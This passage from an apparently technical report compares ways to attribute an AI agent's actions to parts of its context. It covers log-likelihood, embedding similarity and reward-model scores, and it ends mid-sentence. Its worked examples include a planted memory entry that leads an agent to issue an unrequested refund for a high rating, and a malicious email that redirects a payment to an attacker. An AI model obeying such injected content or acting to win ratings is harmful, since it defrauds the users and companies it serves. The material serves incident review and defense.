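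This effect is called surface-form competition. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) gives the example of a model that divides its probability between "Paris" and "PARIS", and tries to limit the problem through consistent formatting in the prompt, which doesn't help with an action that has already been recorded. *Agent Behavior Maps* uses a more general remedy, summing over all of $M$, but *Express Your Doubts* (2025) cautions that this works for simple variants and is hard to extend to others. Since nobody can list every paraphrase of a long message, *Beyond Tokens* (2026) trains a predictor to estimate the total from the model's internal states.

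Log-likelihood can also favour a component because it shares wording with the output. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) compared its method with simple string matching, which selects source sentences that share words with the output. It measured how much better the selected sentences supported the output than the remaining text did. When a model of logical entailment scored that support, the paper's method beat string matching by 0.108 to 0.060 on outputs from Llama 3.1 8B. When length-normalized log-likelihood was the score, string matching did better, which the paper attributes to verbatim phrasing.

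This evidence concerns text answers. For tool calls, the case for a remedy still rests on reasoning, but it is promising because software can often decide whether two calls are equivalent. It can parse both calls and check that the tool and the arguments match, so it would recognize "40" and "40.00" as the same value. This check could not determine whether two free-text arguments, such as the bodies of two emails, are equivalent. Sensitivity to wording is a fault of the score, and a score that compares meanings could in principle avoid it.

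### Contexts that would never occur

Removing a component can leave a context unlike anything in the model's training, and the probabilities may then change because the context is unusual rather than because information is missing. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, one sentence says where John lives, the next says where Charlie lives, and a third says that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John, which adds a new claim to the context as well as removing an old one. Removing a tool call from an agent's trajectory but keeping its result can mislead in a similar way.

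Prefix gain avoids such gaps because every prefix occurred during the run, but scoring the target action after every prefix can still place it where the format doesn't allow it. Just after a tool call, for example, the format requires a tool result, so a refund call would be very improbable regardless of what came before. Its log-likelihood would drop when the tool call enters the context and recover when the result arrives, so the result would get credit even if its content were irrelevant. Treating a tool call and its result as one component should prevent this.

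Another way to limit the damage is to hide a component without deleting it. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) runs ContextCite with the model's attention (the mechanism through which it uses earlier tokens) to the component blocked and every other token left in its original position. This preserves the layout, but "he" would still lose its referent.

Some evidence suggests that removal does limited harm in ordinary documents. When Yuan and colleagues covered random lines with the same total area as the evidence, only 3.7–10.1% of answers changed. Agents may be more vulnerable because their tool calls must follow a strict format, but that is conjecture. The fault lies in how the scheme removes context, so a reward model that judged the action in the same broken context would have the same problem.

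### Credit absorbed by the agent's own reasoning

Agents often write down a reasoning step before they act. Suppose the memory entry leads the agent to write that a refund would earn a high rating, and the agent then issues the refund. The refund call has probability 0.02 with neither the entry nor the reasoning step, 0.60 with the entry alone, and 0.95 with the step, whether or not the entry is present. Leave-one-out gives the step a score of 0.46 and the entry a score of 0, because it removes the entry but keeps the step, which the agent might not have written without the entry. The entry's score therefore measures only its direct effect on the call and leaves out its effect through the reasoning step.

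Prefix gain does better in this case because the entry comes first, so the entry scores 3.40 and the step 0.46. The advantage disappears when the action becomes likely only after the agent has worked something out. If the entry alone raised the action's probability to only 0.03, the entry would score 0.41 and the step 3.46.

Log-likelihood can also miss a source when a statement follows from something earlier in the same answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a response that gives a person's year of birth and then the person's age. The age follows from the year already in the response, so ContextCite may find no source for the age, even though the year came from the context.

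Tang and colleagues call this failure provenance collapse. In one of their examples, an airline agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. The claim comes from the health reason the customer gave and an insurance record, which the agent had combined in an earlier message. A single attribution pass gave the highest score to a tool result that confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance.

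The proposed remedy is to apply attribution repeatedly. At each step, the method selects up to three earlier turns that best explain the target. It stops at messages from the user or the system, follows each tool result back to the call that produced it, and treats any message from the agent as a new target. Averaged over four models, ContextCite reached 84% of the original sources with this method, up from 39%, on ConFETTI, a set of conversations with tool-using agents. On the longer conversations of TauBench, it reached 78%, up from 24%. A scorer based on embedding similarity also improved, from 59% to 81% on ConFETTI, which is good evidence that applying attribution only once causes much of the failure. However, language models produced the reference annotations, so the percentages measure agreement with those annotations, not with known causes.

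Distance in the conversation doesn't fully explain why indirect sources are missed. Among ConFETTI sources within four turns of the target, a single pass of an attention-based method found 65% of those the target used directly, but only 30% of those two or three steps removed.

Repeated attribution can also lead to the wrong source, because after the first pass Tang and colleagues explain the whole of each earlier message, not just the part that mattered to the target. For example, if the agent's reasoning covered both the refund and the delivery address, the search could trace the address back to an irrelevant source.

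Other methods try to measure indirect influence more systematically. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, starts with a matrix of direct contributions between tokens. The square of the matrix captures influence through one intermediate token, the cube captures influence through two, and so on, and the method combines these powers. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, build a causal model of a reasoning trace and use log-probabilities to estimate how much each unit affects later ones. On five datasets and four reasoning models, their attributions matched the models' behaviour under perturbation better than those of the alternatives they tested.

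The most direct test would be to remove the memory entry, let the agent write its reasoning again, and then score the refund. This would measure both the entry's direct effect on the refund and its effect through the reasoning. The agent may reason differently each time, so a reviewer would need to average over several runs.

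## What does embedding similarity measure?

A score that compared meanings would not penalize an agent for writing "40" instead of "40.00". This is the main attraction of the embedding similarity that Qian and colleagues propose. However, the term covers two procedures, one that compares the agent's action with the context and one that compares the action with what the agent does when the context changes.

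### Sentence embeddings and cosine similarity

The list of numbers that an embedding model produces, called a vector, has the same length for every text. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, describe a widely used design. A language model called BERT produces one vector for each token, and a step called pooling combines these into a single vector, by default by taking their mean. Reimers and Gurevych trained the model on pairs of sentences with labels for whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To compare two texts, they take the cosine of the angle between the vectors $x$ and $y$:

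$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}.$$

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The cosines from the best version had an average rank correlation of 0.77 with people's ratings of relatedness on seven datasets of sentence pairs. Averaging BERT's token vectors without the extra training gave 0.55. But the ratings mostly concern subject matter. Cao (2025) points out in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* that the usual rating scale gives some credit to texts that only share a topic and has no rule for negation.

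The model computes each text's vector separately, which makes the comparison less accurate when details matter. Reimers and Gurevych tested models on detecting whether two arguments had the same claim and the same reason for it. On topics absent from training, their model's correlation with human ratings was about 7 points lower than that of a BERT model that processed both arguments together. In attribution, the context has the same vector whichever action the reviewer wants to explain, so the details that mattered to that action get no extra weight.

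Cosines also have no common scale across embedding models. In *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026), contradictory sentence pairs had a mean cosine of 0.30 under one embedding model and 0.80 under a fine-tuned version of the same model. A reviewer can compare scores from a single model, but a threshold chosen for one model may be meaningless for another.

### Similarity between the context and the action

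Let $E$ be the embedding model, $a$ the target action and $C_S$ the context with only the components in $S$. Context-action similarity is

$$u(S) = \cos\big(E(C_S), E(a)\big).$$

This formula does not use the agent's model. Suppose two agents receive the same messages, policy and memory, and both issue the same refund, one because of the memory entry and the other because of the policy. Each component gets the same score in both runs because the texts are the same. The score therefore reflects how much subject matter a component shares with the decision, rather than how much it influenced the decision.

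Embedding similarity can score a piece of context too high or too low. A help page about refunds can score high even if the agent would have issued the refund without it. A customer's "yes, go ahead" can score low because it shares almost no content with a call that cancels a flight, although the agent may have needed that reply before it could act.

Evidence from other tasks fits this account. Adeola compared news articles with machine-written summaries, which, like an agent's actions, are much shorter than the text they draw on. The cosine similarity between article and summary correlated at 0.41 with expert ratings of relevance, but only at 0.21 with ratings of factual consistency. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested whether language models could recognize researchers by name. Biographies that showed recognition had a mean similarity of 0.88 to the reference text. The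 mean for the others was still 0.80, although many were fabricated, since even an invented biography of a computer scientist is about computer science.

### Dilution in a long context

Mean pooling causes a further problem as the context grows. Suppose the memory entry and the refund call have the same unit vector, and an unrelated component has a unit vector at right angles to it. The unrelated component alone has a cosine of 0 with the call. Adding the memory entry raises the cosine to $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, because the mean of the two vectors lies halfway between them.

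If nine unrelated components come first and point in the same direction, the same entry raises the cosine only to $1/\sqrt{82} \approx 0.11$. If the nine are instead at right angles to one another, their mean is shorter and the entry raises the cosine to $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$. The entry matches the call equally well in all three cases.

One long component can have the same effect as many short ones, because the mean is over tokens. If a 20-token memory entry followed a 180-token tool result on another subject, the cosine would also be 0.11.

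With prefix gain, dilution favours components that come early. A component whose cosine with the action is only 0.3 could gain about 0.21 in second place, nearly twice what the perfect match gains in tenth place. Unrelated components can get negative credit. In the two-component example, adding a second unrelated component after the memory entry, in the same direction as the first, would lower the cosine from 0.71 to 0.45.

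These figures are based on the simplifying assumption that each component's vector is unaffected by the surrounding text. In real embedding models, token vectors depend on that text. Some models also avoid averaging. Adeola chose one that uses the last token's vector, partly out of concern that a mean would dilute small changes. That model processes only the first 1,024 tokens of a text, so in a long trajectory every component past the limit would have a gain of exactly zero.

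A reviewer could avoid dilution by embedding each component separately and comparing it with the action's embedding, but some components make sense only in context. For example, the embedding of "Yes, go ahead" would not reflect the question it answers.

### Similarity between two outputs

Output similarity requires running the agent again. Let $a_S$ be the action that the agent generates when its context contains only the components in $S$. The score is

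$$u(S) = \cos\big(E(a_S), E(a)\big).$$

This formula differs from the previous one only in replacing the context with a new action, but that changes what a reviewer can conclude from the score. In context-action similarity, removing the memory entry only alters one of the texts being compared. In output similarity, the reviewer intervenes by removing the entry from the agent's input and observing what the agent does. If the agent stops issuing refunds, that is evidence that the entry influenced it. If the agent also writes its reasoning again, the score includes the entry's indirect effect through that reasoning.

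*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) uses output similarity to measure how much an agent's answer depends on each of its tools. The agent answers a request with all its tools, then answers it again with each tool missing in turn and with random subsets of the tools. An embedding model converts the answers to vectors. The value of each subset is the cosine similarity between its answer and the original, and the method estimates each tool's Shapley value from these similarities. With eight tools, it needs about 130 runs instead of the 256 an exact calculation would need.

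Horovicz tested the method with GPT-4o-mini on requests from API-Bank, a benchmark with working tools. The requests involved arithmetic, share prices or facts from Wikipedia, so the right tool for each was obvious.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Repeat the attribution three times for nine requests, with three tools | The scores had a mean cosine of 0.945 between runs, and the expected tool always ranked first |
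| Remove one tool and compare the answers | Similarity fell by 0.67 without the highest-scoring tool and by 0.05 without the lowest-scoring one |
| Add four irrelevant tools to the three relevant ones | The expected tool averaged 0.53 and the irrelevant tools 0.07; the expected tool ranked first for six of seven requests |
| Compare three kinds of request, with six tools | The expected tool averaged 0.45 for arithmetic, 0.55 for finance and 0.57 for general knowledge, and ranked first for 86% of requests |

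The method can evidently pick out a tool that a request clearly needs. The second test adds less evidence than it appears to. Horovicz measured the fall in "quality" with the same kind of similarity that produced the scores, and the Shapley calculation already includes the runs with one tool missing, so it would be surprising if the scores and the fall in quality disagreed. An independent check would measure whether the answers became less accurate when a tool was removed.

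A call log might also have identified the right tool for most of these requests. Horovicz argues that a log can't show how much a tool mattered, because an agent may call a tool often and gain little from it. That is a good reason to use the method, but none of the four tests isolates such a tool. The scores measure the effect of having a tool available, not the effect of what it returned or what the user wrote. The same formula could measure the effect of a memory entry on a refund, though Horovicz did not try this.

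### Random variation between runs

Language models usually sample each token from the probabilities they compute, so an agent may act differently in two runs with the same context. Suppose that with the full context, it issues a refund in 60% of runs and looks up the parcel in the rest. Without the memory entry, it issues a refund in only 2% of runs. The recorded action is a refund, and the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the refund call and the lookup call is 0.50.

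The average similarity to the recorded refund is then 0.80 with the full context and 0.51 without the entry, a drop of 0.29. A reviewer who ran the agent only once in each context would often miss the drop, because the two runs would produce the same call about 40% of the time.

A reviewer might also introduce a systematic error by giving the full context a score of 1 without running the agent again, since the recorded action is identical to itself. The memory entry's drop would then be 0.49, and a component with no influence would have a drop of 0.20. AgentSHAP defines the value of the full set of tools in this way. Horovicz doesn't report the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, or how similar two answers are when every tool is available, so some of the credit that irrelevant tools received may reflect ordinary variation. The reviewer can correct the error by running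 the agent several times in the unaltered context too and using the average similarity as the baseline.

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows how randomness affects Shapley values based on output similarity. The values add up to the difference between the scores for the full and the empty context only if the scores of all intermediate subsets cancel out. If the model generates a new output each time the calculation needs a subset, the scores for the same subset differ and no longer cancel.

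Storing one output per subset and reusing it restores the correct total and saves model calls, but as Naudot and colleagues point out, it also makes the model look less random than it is. Averaging over several outputs gives a more stable estimate of the typical effect, but the total is exact only if the reviewer also reuses the averages instead of recalculating them every time.

*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) separates the noise from each step of a similar method, where one prompt generates a summary and another scores it. If the scoring errors are independent, the variance of the score is the sum of the variances from the two steps. An embedding model should give the same text the same vector every time, apart from small numerical differences, so output similarity largely avoids scoring noise. Generation noise can still be large, as in the refund example.

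### Four hard cases

The two uses of similarity fail differently when the action depends on a small detail. The table shows the results we would expect from their definitions.

| Case | Context-action similarity | Output similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A clinical note tells the agent to withhold a drug, and the agent passes this on; without the note it would write "administer" | A note with the opposite instruction would score about the same | The instruction reverses, but the drop is small |
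| A malicious email makes the agent send money to Mallory instead of Alice | The user's request to pay Alice may outrank the email | The recipient changes, but the drop is small |
| An invoice makes the agent use an account number with one wrong digit | Invoices with the right and wrong numbers would score about the same | The account changes, but the drop is small |
| A document discusses refunds without affecting the agent's decision to issue one | The document may score highly | The action stays the same, so the drop is correctly near zero |

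Output similarity handles the last case because it tests whether the document had any effect. In the other three, the agent's behaviour changes in an important way, but the embedding may hardly change.

**Negation.** Cao used ten embedding models to compare sentences with their own negations and with other sentences. The models rated the negation as closer than the other sentence in 51.57% of cases when people had rated the other sentence as roughly similar in meaning, and in 99.27% when people had rated it as very dissimilar. The models did better with close paraphrases, which they rated as closer than the negation in 77.25% of cases.

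A likely reason is that embedding models learn what words mean from the words around them, and opposites tend to occur near similar words (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*). In that paper's example, a common model gave "Global warming is real" a cosine of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" but only 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real." Long sentences can make the problem worse. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, negating one of two nearly identical sentences of about 40 words raised their cosine from 0.96 to 0.98.

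A single example proves little, but *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) describes this as a well-known problem for small but important changes in longer texts.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found the same weakness in working software. He audited a check that compares an instruction with a rewritten version and raises an alarm if their cosine falls below 0.60. The check missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and had a cosine of 0.9608. A similar reversal in the table's first case would give the clinical note a drop of about 0.04. The check also accepted all 15 faithful rewrites, so the threshold was clearly too low, but even the best threshold for the test data would have done little better than chance.

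Adeola paired each of 8,327 short texts with a near-copy that changed one fact, such as beryllium in place of magnesium, and a faithful rewrite in a different style. The original embedding model placed the near-copy closer to the source in 99.58% of cases. The mean cosine similarity to the source was 0.9919 for the near-copies and 0.8269 for the rewrites.

If output similarity behaved the same way on an agent's messages, a component that changed only the style would produce a drop of about 0.17, and one that changed a fact would produce a drop of about 0.008, so the first would get about 21 times as much credit. This comparison overstates the problem, because the rewrites were on average about five times as long as the sources. In the quarter of cases where the rewrites lengthened the source least, the near-copies still scored 0.12 higher than the rewrites on average, though even those rewrites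 could be more than three times as long as the source.

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each paired with two answers that differed only in the number. The models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time on average, and 50% of the time for four-digit integers, which is no better than guessing. Comparing the sizes of numbers is harder than noticing that two account numbers differ, but the results suggest that a number's meaning has little effect on the text's embedding.

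*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 models on physical quantities and found that similarity depended heavily on shared characters. Two of the models examined in detail scored 2.5 metres as more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres. Larger models were not clearly better. A payment amount ten times too large could therefore still score as very similar to the correct one.

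### How far better embeddings would help

Despite these results, some embeddings may contain information about reversals. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but paraphrase it by replacing most of the words, so an ordinary test mixes the effects of meaning and wording. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best of nine model configurations scored a random paraphrase above a random reversal with probability 0.79 to 0.90. The samples were small, and the configuration in the audited software stayed near chance.

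Ranking is also easier than setting a threshold. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) found that a correct answer had higher cosine similarity to the question than a false one written by a person in 69–78% of pairs. With false answers from the benchmark HaluEval, this rose to 88–97%. Yet *The Semantic Illusion* (2025), which applied a threshold to similarity-based scores, reported a false positive rate of 100% on HaluEval. The two papers used different detectors, so their results are only loosely comparable. Attribution ranks components within one trajectory, so it depends less on a universal threshold than a safety check does.

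Training can make embeddings more sensitive to particular changes, but it usually makes them worse at other tasks. Truong and colleagues fine-tuned a model on negated and hedged sentences, which raised its score on a test of negation in document search from 8.10 to 40.56, where random guessing scores 25. Its average score on general search tasks fell from 43.10 to 35.75. Adeola's fine-tuned model still gave the higher score to the altered near-copy in about 71% of cases, and it became worse at recognizing when one sentence implies another.

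Cao avoids retraining by giving more weight to the parts of the vector that best distinguish negations from paraphrases. A reviewer can switch these weights off when only the topic matters. Reweighting helped much less with numbers. Opitz and Michail found that it raised the average rank correlation between embedding similarity and physical closeness from 0.33 to 0.36 on held-out examples.

### Where similarity is useful

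Tolerance of rewording helps when the target action is a message, such as an apology for a late parcel. Adeola's tests include texts that other researchers had rewritten in several styles. The original embedding model ranked a restyled version of a text above a different text in 99.87% of cases. If an agent grants a request in different words each time but refuses it when a component is removed, embeddings may group the approvals together, although a refusal that reuses their wording could still look similar.

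Output similarity is also suitable when removing a component leads to a completely different kind of action, for example when an agent without a share-price tool can no longer answer the question. Output similarity needs only the agent's inputs and outputs, so it works with commercial models whose token probabilities are not available.

Embeddings place "40" close to "40.00" but also close to "400", so a reviewer should use them for free text and compare the structured parts of a tool call exactly. In the Mallory case, an exact comparison would detect that the recipient changed when the reviewer removed the malicious email, even if the cosine similarity barely changed. The reviewer would still need repeated runs, because the agent might choose a different recipient by chance.

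Reviewers can use context-action similarity more narrowly, to search an old log for passages about the same subject as the action, even if nobody can run the agent again. The passages they find are candidates for a closer look, and a reviewer who can still run the agent should test them by removing them from its context.

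## What does a reward model measure, and can its score be used for attribution?

A payment to the right person and a payment to a thief may have similar embeddings. The reward model that Qian and colleagues propose should give them different scores, because it is trained on judgements about which outputs are better. Developers mostly use reward models for other purposes, such as training language models or choosing the best of several answers, and those purposes determine which comparisons between scores are meaningful.

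### Training on preferences

Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, surveys the main designs. The simplest is a language model with an extra output layer that returns one number instead of text. Its training data consist of prompts, each with two responses and a label for the better one. Let $y^+$ be the preferred response to a prompt $x$, $y^-$ the rejected one and $r$ the score, or reward. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, gives the probability of that preference as

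$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, summed over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big).$$

If the preferred response scores 2 and the other 0, the predicted probability of the preference is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 2.13. Scores of 102 and 100 would give the same loss as 2 and 0, because the loss depends only on the difference. To rate an agent, a reviewer would use the context as the prompt and the target action as the response.

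### Single steps and written verdicts

Some reward models learn from labels of right and wrong instead of preferences. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, define the ideal reward for this kind as the probability that a response is correct given the prompt. An outcome reward model scores the finished response. A process reward model scores the work after each step $k$:

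$$r(x, y_{1:k}) = P(y_{1:k} \text{ is correct} \mid x).$$

Lightman and colleagues used step-by-step labels of this kind for mathematical reasoning in 2023, and Qian and colleagues cite that work as a model for their proposed score. A step-level score suits agents better than an outcome score because the target action is usually one step in a longer run.

A correct step is harder to define for an agent than for a proof. *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025), a benchmark of reward models for agents that operate desktop software, defines a step as correct if it raises the probability that the agent will complete its task. If the task is to satisfy the customer, an unrequested refund could meet this definition and still break company policy.

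Generative reward models, often called judges, write out an assessment. A reviewer can include the company's policy in their instructions and read the reasons for a low rating. The assessment must then be turned into a number, which *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) did in two ways. For open models, it averaged the possible rating digits, weighted by their probabilities, so a judge that gives a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 1 with probability 0.4 gives a score of 2.8. For closed models, it averaged ten sampled ratings. If the ratings are whole numbers, this average moves in steps of 0.1, which limits how small an effect it can detect.

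The other candidate that Qian and colleagues cite comes from *SafeWork-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model of the same name. Its developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and learns from the scores they receive. Fixed rules were generally insufficient to produce those scores, so the developers built separate verifiers for safety, values and knowledge. None is an obvious match for the refund case, where the payment is wrong because it breaks a rule specific to the company. The payment endangers nobody and contains no false claim, and a verifier of general values may well give its generosity a high score.

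### Credit for a fixed action

Let $r(C_S, a)$ be the reward for the target action $a$ when the reward model receives only the components in $S$. Reward attribution uses this as the scoring function, $u(S) = r(C_S, a)$. The reward gain of a component is its prefix gain under this score,

$$g_i = r(C_{\le i}, a) - r(C_{\le i-1}, a),$$

and the leave-one-out drop carries over in the same way. The action stays fixed throughout.

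Suppose the agent that pays Mallory instead of Alice after reading a malicious email also looks Mallory up before paying, in a directory that lists her as an approved supplier. The numbers below are invented.

| Component added | Probability of paying Mallory | Log-likelihood gain | Reward for paying Mallory | Reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request to pay Alice | 0.001 | – | −3.0 | – |
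| Malicious email | 0.90 | 6.80 | −3.2 | −0.2 |
| Directory entry for Mallory | 0.92 | 0.02 | −2.0 | 1.2 |

Log-likelihood ranks the email first by a wide margin. Reward gain ranks the directory entry first and the email last, even though the reward model's scores are correct. An instruction from a stranger gives the agent no right to pay her, so the reward should be low with or without the email. The directory entry raises the reward because it makes the payment a little easier to defend, although the agent would almost certainly have paid without it.

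The same would happen with other numbers. As with context-action similarity, the acting model doesn't appear in the formula, so the score cannot reflect what led that model to act. Removing a component changes only the information the reward model uses to rate the action. The gain therefore measures how much the component helps justify the action.

Context that justifies a decision often also influences it. If a customer asks for a refund and the policy allows it, both the request and the policy may raise the probability of the refund and its reward. But context can also influence a decision without justifying it, and the runs where this happens are the ones a safety reviewer most wants to explain.

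A worse reward model could give a more accurate attribution in the Mallory case. If the malicious email also misled the reward model and raised the reward to 2.0, the email would have a gain of 5.0 and rank first. With a reward model more resistant to such emails, the email would rank lower again, even though it is the true cause.

Ranking components by the size of the gain and ignoring its sign would not fix the method, because the size does not show whether a component influenced the decision. A reward model that classified the email as an attack might lower the reward from −3 to −6, which would rank the email first. But the reward would fall just as much if the agent had ignored the email and paid Mallory because of a mix-up in its own records.

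### When appropriateness is the question

One defense of the reward score is that reviewers don't always want the cause. A reviewer who already knows that a memory entry prompted the refund may next want to know whether anything in the record warranted it. Log-likelihood doesn't measure that, but a reward model is at least designed to.

For this purpose, the reward given the full context is more useful than the gains. In the Mallory example it is −2.0, which is low enough to alert a reviewer who knows the usual reward for proper payments. A reviewer who saw only the ranking would not see that the reward is low, because the last component raised it.

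Negative reward gains could also reveal rules that should have stopped the agent but didn't, which a measure of influence would miss. Suppose the company's policy requires a manager's approval for every refund, and the agent ignores this requirement completely. The clause has a log-likelihood gain near zero because it didn't affect the agent. Its reward gain should be strongly negative because it makes an unapproved refund improper.

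All this depends on the reward model having learned to apply company policy rather than, say, to predict customer satisfaction. Even if its standard is suitable, the arithmetic of the gains is a second problem.

### Rewards from different contexts

The Bradley-Terry loss compares two responses to the same prompt. Attribution does the opposite, since it compares one action across several contexts. As Modrzejewski and Radzikowski explain, adding any function of the prompt to the reward,

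$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x),$$

leaves every difference within a prompt unchanged. The loss is the same for $r$ and $r'$, so preference training gives no reason to choose one over the other. For reward attribution, however, the gain becomes

$$g'_i = g_i + c(C_{\le i}) - c(C_{\le i-1}).$$

Two reward models could agree on every preference between two actions and still give opposite attributions. A large gain in score when a component is added might mean that the component justifies the action, or only that it makes the model score every action higher.

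Comparing the action with an alternative $\bar a$ removes the ambiguity, much as it does for log-likelihood. The reviewer scores both actions in each context and tracks the margin $r(C, a) - r(C, \bar a)$, from which $c(C)$ cancels. Suppose the memory entry raises the reward for a refund from 1 to 2 and the reward for looking up the parcel from 3 to 4. The refund's gain is 1, but the margin stays at −2, so the entry has not made the refund any more preferable to the lookup. The result still depends on which alternative the reviewer chooses.

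Results from Modrzejewski and Radzikowski suggest that the offset $c(x)$ is not entirely arbitrary in practice. They used six reward models to score four responses to each of 378 prompts, all rated by people for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the top 30% overall. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average reward of separately generated responses to the same prompt. This preserved the order within every prompt, but the mean rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points across the six models, so the prompt-level part of the scores evidently contained information about quality.

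That is mildly reassuring, but the prompts in this experiment were unrelated requests, some of which had better responses than others. For attribution, the offset must behave sensibly when two contexts differ by a single memory entry or policy clause, which is a much finer comparison.

Training can also fix the offset. When a model is trained to predict ratings, the loss increases if its average reward for a prompt differs from that prompt's average rating. A model that predicts the probability of correctness also has a fixed scale. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with and without each prompt's average rating as a target. Including this target raised the mean rating of the selected responses by 0.118 points for the larger of two model sizes.

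The models trained without that target were slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt, with 76.1% accuracy against 75.3%. Standard benchmarks such as RewardBench test only comparisons within a prompt, so they can be misleading when used to choose a reward model for attribution. The top model's scores could be less comparable across contexts than those of a lower-ranked model.

### Quality scores for regenerated outputs

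The offset also cancels if the reward model always receives the same context and only the output changes. This requires running the agent again, as output similarity does. Let $a_S$ be what the agent does when it has only the components in $S$. The score is then

$$v(S) = r(C, a_S),$$

and a component gets credit for making the output better, whatever that output is. Researchers already use scores of this kind as the value function for Shapley values, though for other purposes than explaining a recorded action.

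*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* uses the method to decide how a platform should pay the people whose texts it summarizes. In its tests, a language model summarized eight Amazon reviews to answer a question about a product, and a prompted language model rated the summary. Each review's Shapley value shows how much it added to the summary's usefulness, and would be negative if the review made the summary worse. Splitting the credit equally differed from these values by more than 150% on average, and splitting it by each review's relevance to the question differed by more than 30%, partly because relevance scores also give credit for repeated information.

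*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* assigns credit to agents instead of documents. Three agents answered separate parts of a medical question, and each group of agents was scored by the points its combined answer earned under a rubric of weighted criteria. Exact Shapley values over 50 questions served as the reference. The leave-one-out ranking had a rank correlation of 0.575 with the reference, compared with 0.479 when a language model assigned the credit directly.

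Both papers attribute the quality of an output, so a document that supplied an accurate but useless sentence would get little credit, even if the summary repeated the sentence word for word. *Semantic Cooperative Games* also reports that some agents did little of the work that the rubric rewarded, yet could ruin the result when the experimenters corrupted their output.

For the Mallory case, however, this version of the score clearly works better than reward attribution for a fixed action. Suppose the agent pays Mallory in 90% of runs with the email and Alice in the rest, and always pays Alice without it. Given the full context, the reward is −2 for paying Mallory and 4 for paying Alice. The average reward is −1.4 with the email and 4 without it, so the email contributes −5.4. The nonzero score indicates that the email influenced the decision, and the negative sign indicates that the influence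 was bad.

Attribution with a reward score would miss an influence that replaced one good action with another. If an email persuaded the agent to pay an equally legitimate supplier first, the reward might not change. The method also explains the average quality of the agent's actions, whereas an incident review usually starts from one recorded action. Neither paper tested an attack like this one, so the advantage is inferred from the definitions.

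### Accuracy on agents' steps

Every version of the score is affected by the reward model's errors. *CUARewardBench* measured these errors for language models that process screenshots as well as text. Expert annotators labelled 272 runs as successes or failures and 346 single steps as good or bad, and seven models were tested against these labels under several prompts. The best accuracy was 82.0% for whole runs and 67.9% for steps. The lowest accuracy for steps was 52.0%, slightly below the 52.6% that a judge would get by approving every step.

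The best result for steps came from a prompt that showed the run only up to the step in question, which is close to what a reward model would receive in reward attribution. With this prompt, the model approved 89.0% of the good steps, but also 55.5% of the bad ones. When the same model could also see the rest of the run, including what the step led to, it approved 66.1% of the good steps and 32.3% of the bad ones, although the two prompts also differed in strictness.

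These figures may be too pessimistic. The annotators deliberately chose bad steps that looked reasonable, so ordinary mistakes are probably easier to catch. All the judges were open models available in 2025, and newer models may do better. The labels concern progress on a task, and a judge could be better or worse at applying a policy.

Attribution compares two verdicts, one with a component in the context and one without it, so an error in either can distort the result. Suppose a judge is wrong 32% of the time and the component has no bearing on the action. If the judge's errors in the two contexts were independent, the verdict would change in $2 \times 0.32 \times 0.68 \approx 44\%$ of cases, and the component would wrongly get credit or blame. The true rate should be lower, because the two contexts share almost all their text and the errors are therefore unlikely to be independent. A reviewer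 could estimate it by adding components known to be irrelevant and counting how often the verdict changes.

*CUARewardBench* also tried using three judges and accepting a verdict only when all three agreed. This raised the share of approvals that were correct to 81.7% and the share of rejections that were correct to 85.1%. However, the reported rates imply that the judges agreed on only about 45% of the steps. A leave-one-out drop needs a verdict in both the full and the reduced context, so it would often be unavailable.

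Of 53 mistakes that the strongest model made on whole runs, 30.2% came from misreading screenshots, a source of error that text logs would remove. Another 35.8% came from faulty reasoning about facts that the model had interpreted correctly. In one case it identified the agent's decimal separator setting as correct, then reversed that verdict after further reasoning.

### Reward models that neglect the prompt

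Whether an action is appropriate depends on the context, so a reward model needs to use the context. Results from Xu and colleagues suggest that some reward models barely use it. They gave small reward models solutions to mathematics problems and removed different parts of the input. Removing the question generally changed the scores less than removing half of the solution. When a reward model chose one of 16 solutions, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% for a single solution.

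The consequence for attribution follows from writing the reward as two parts:

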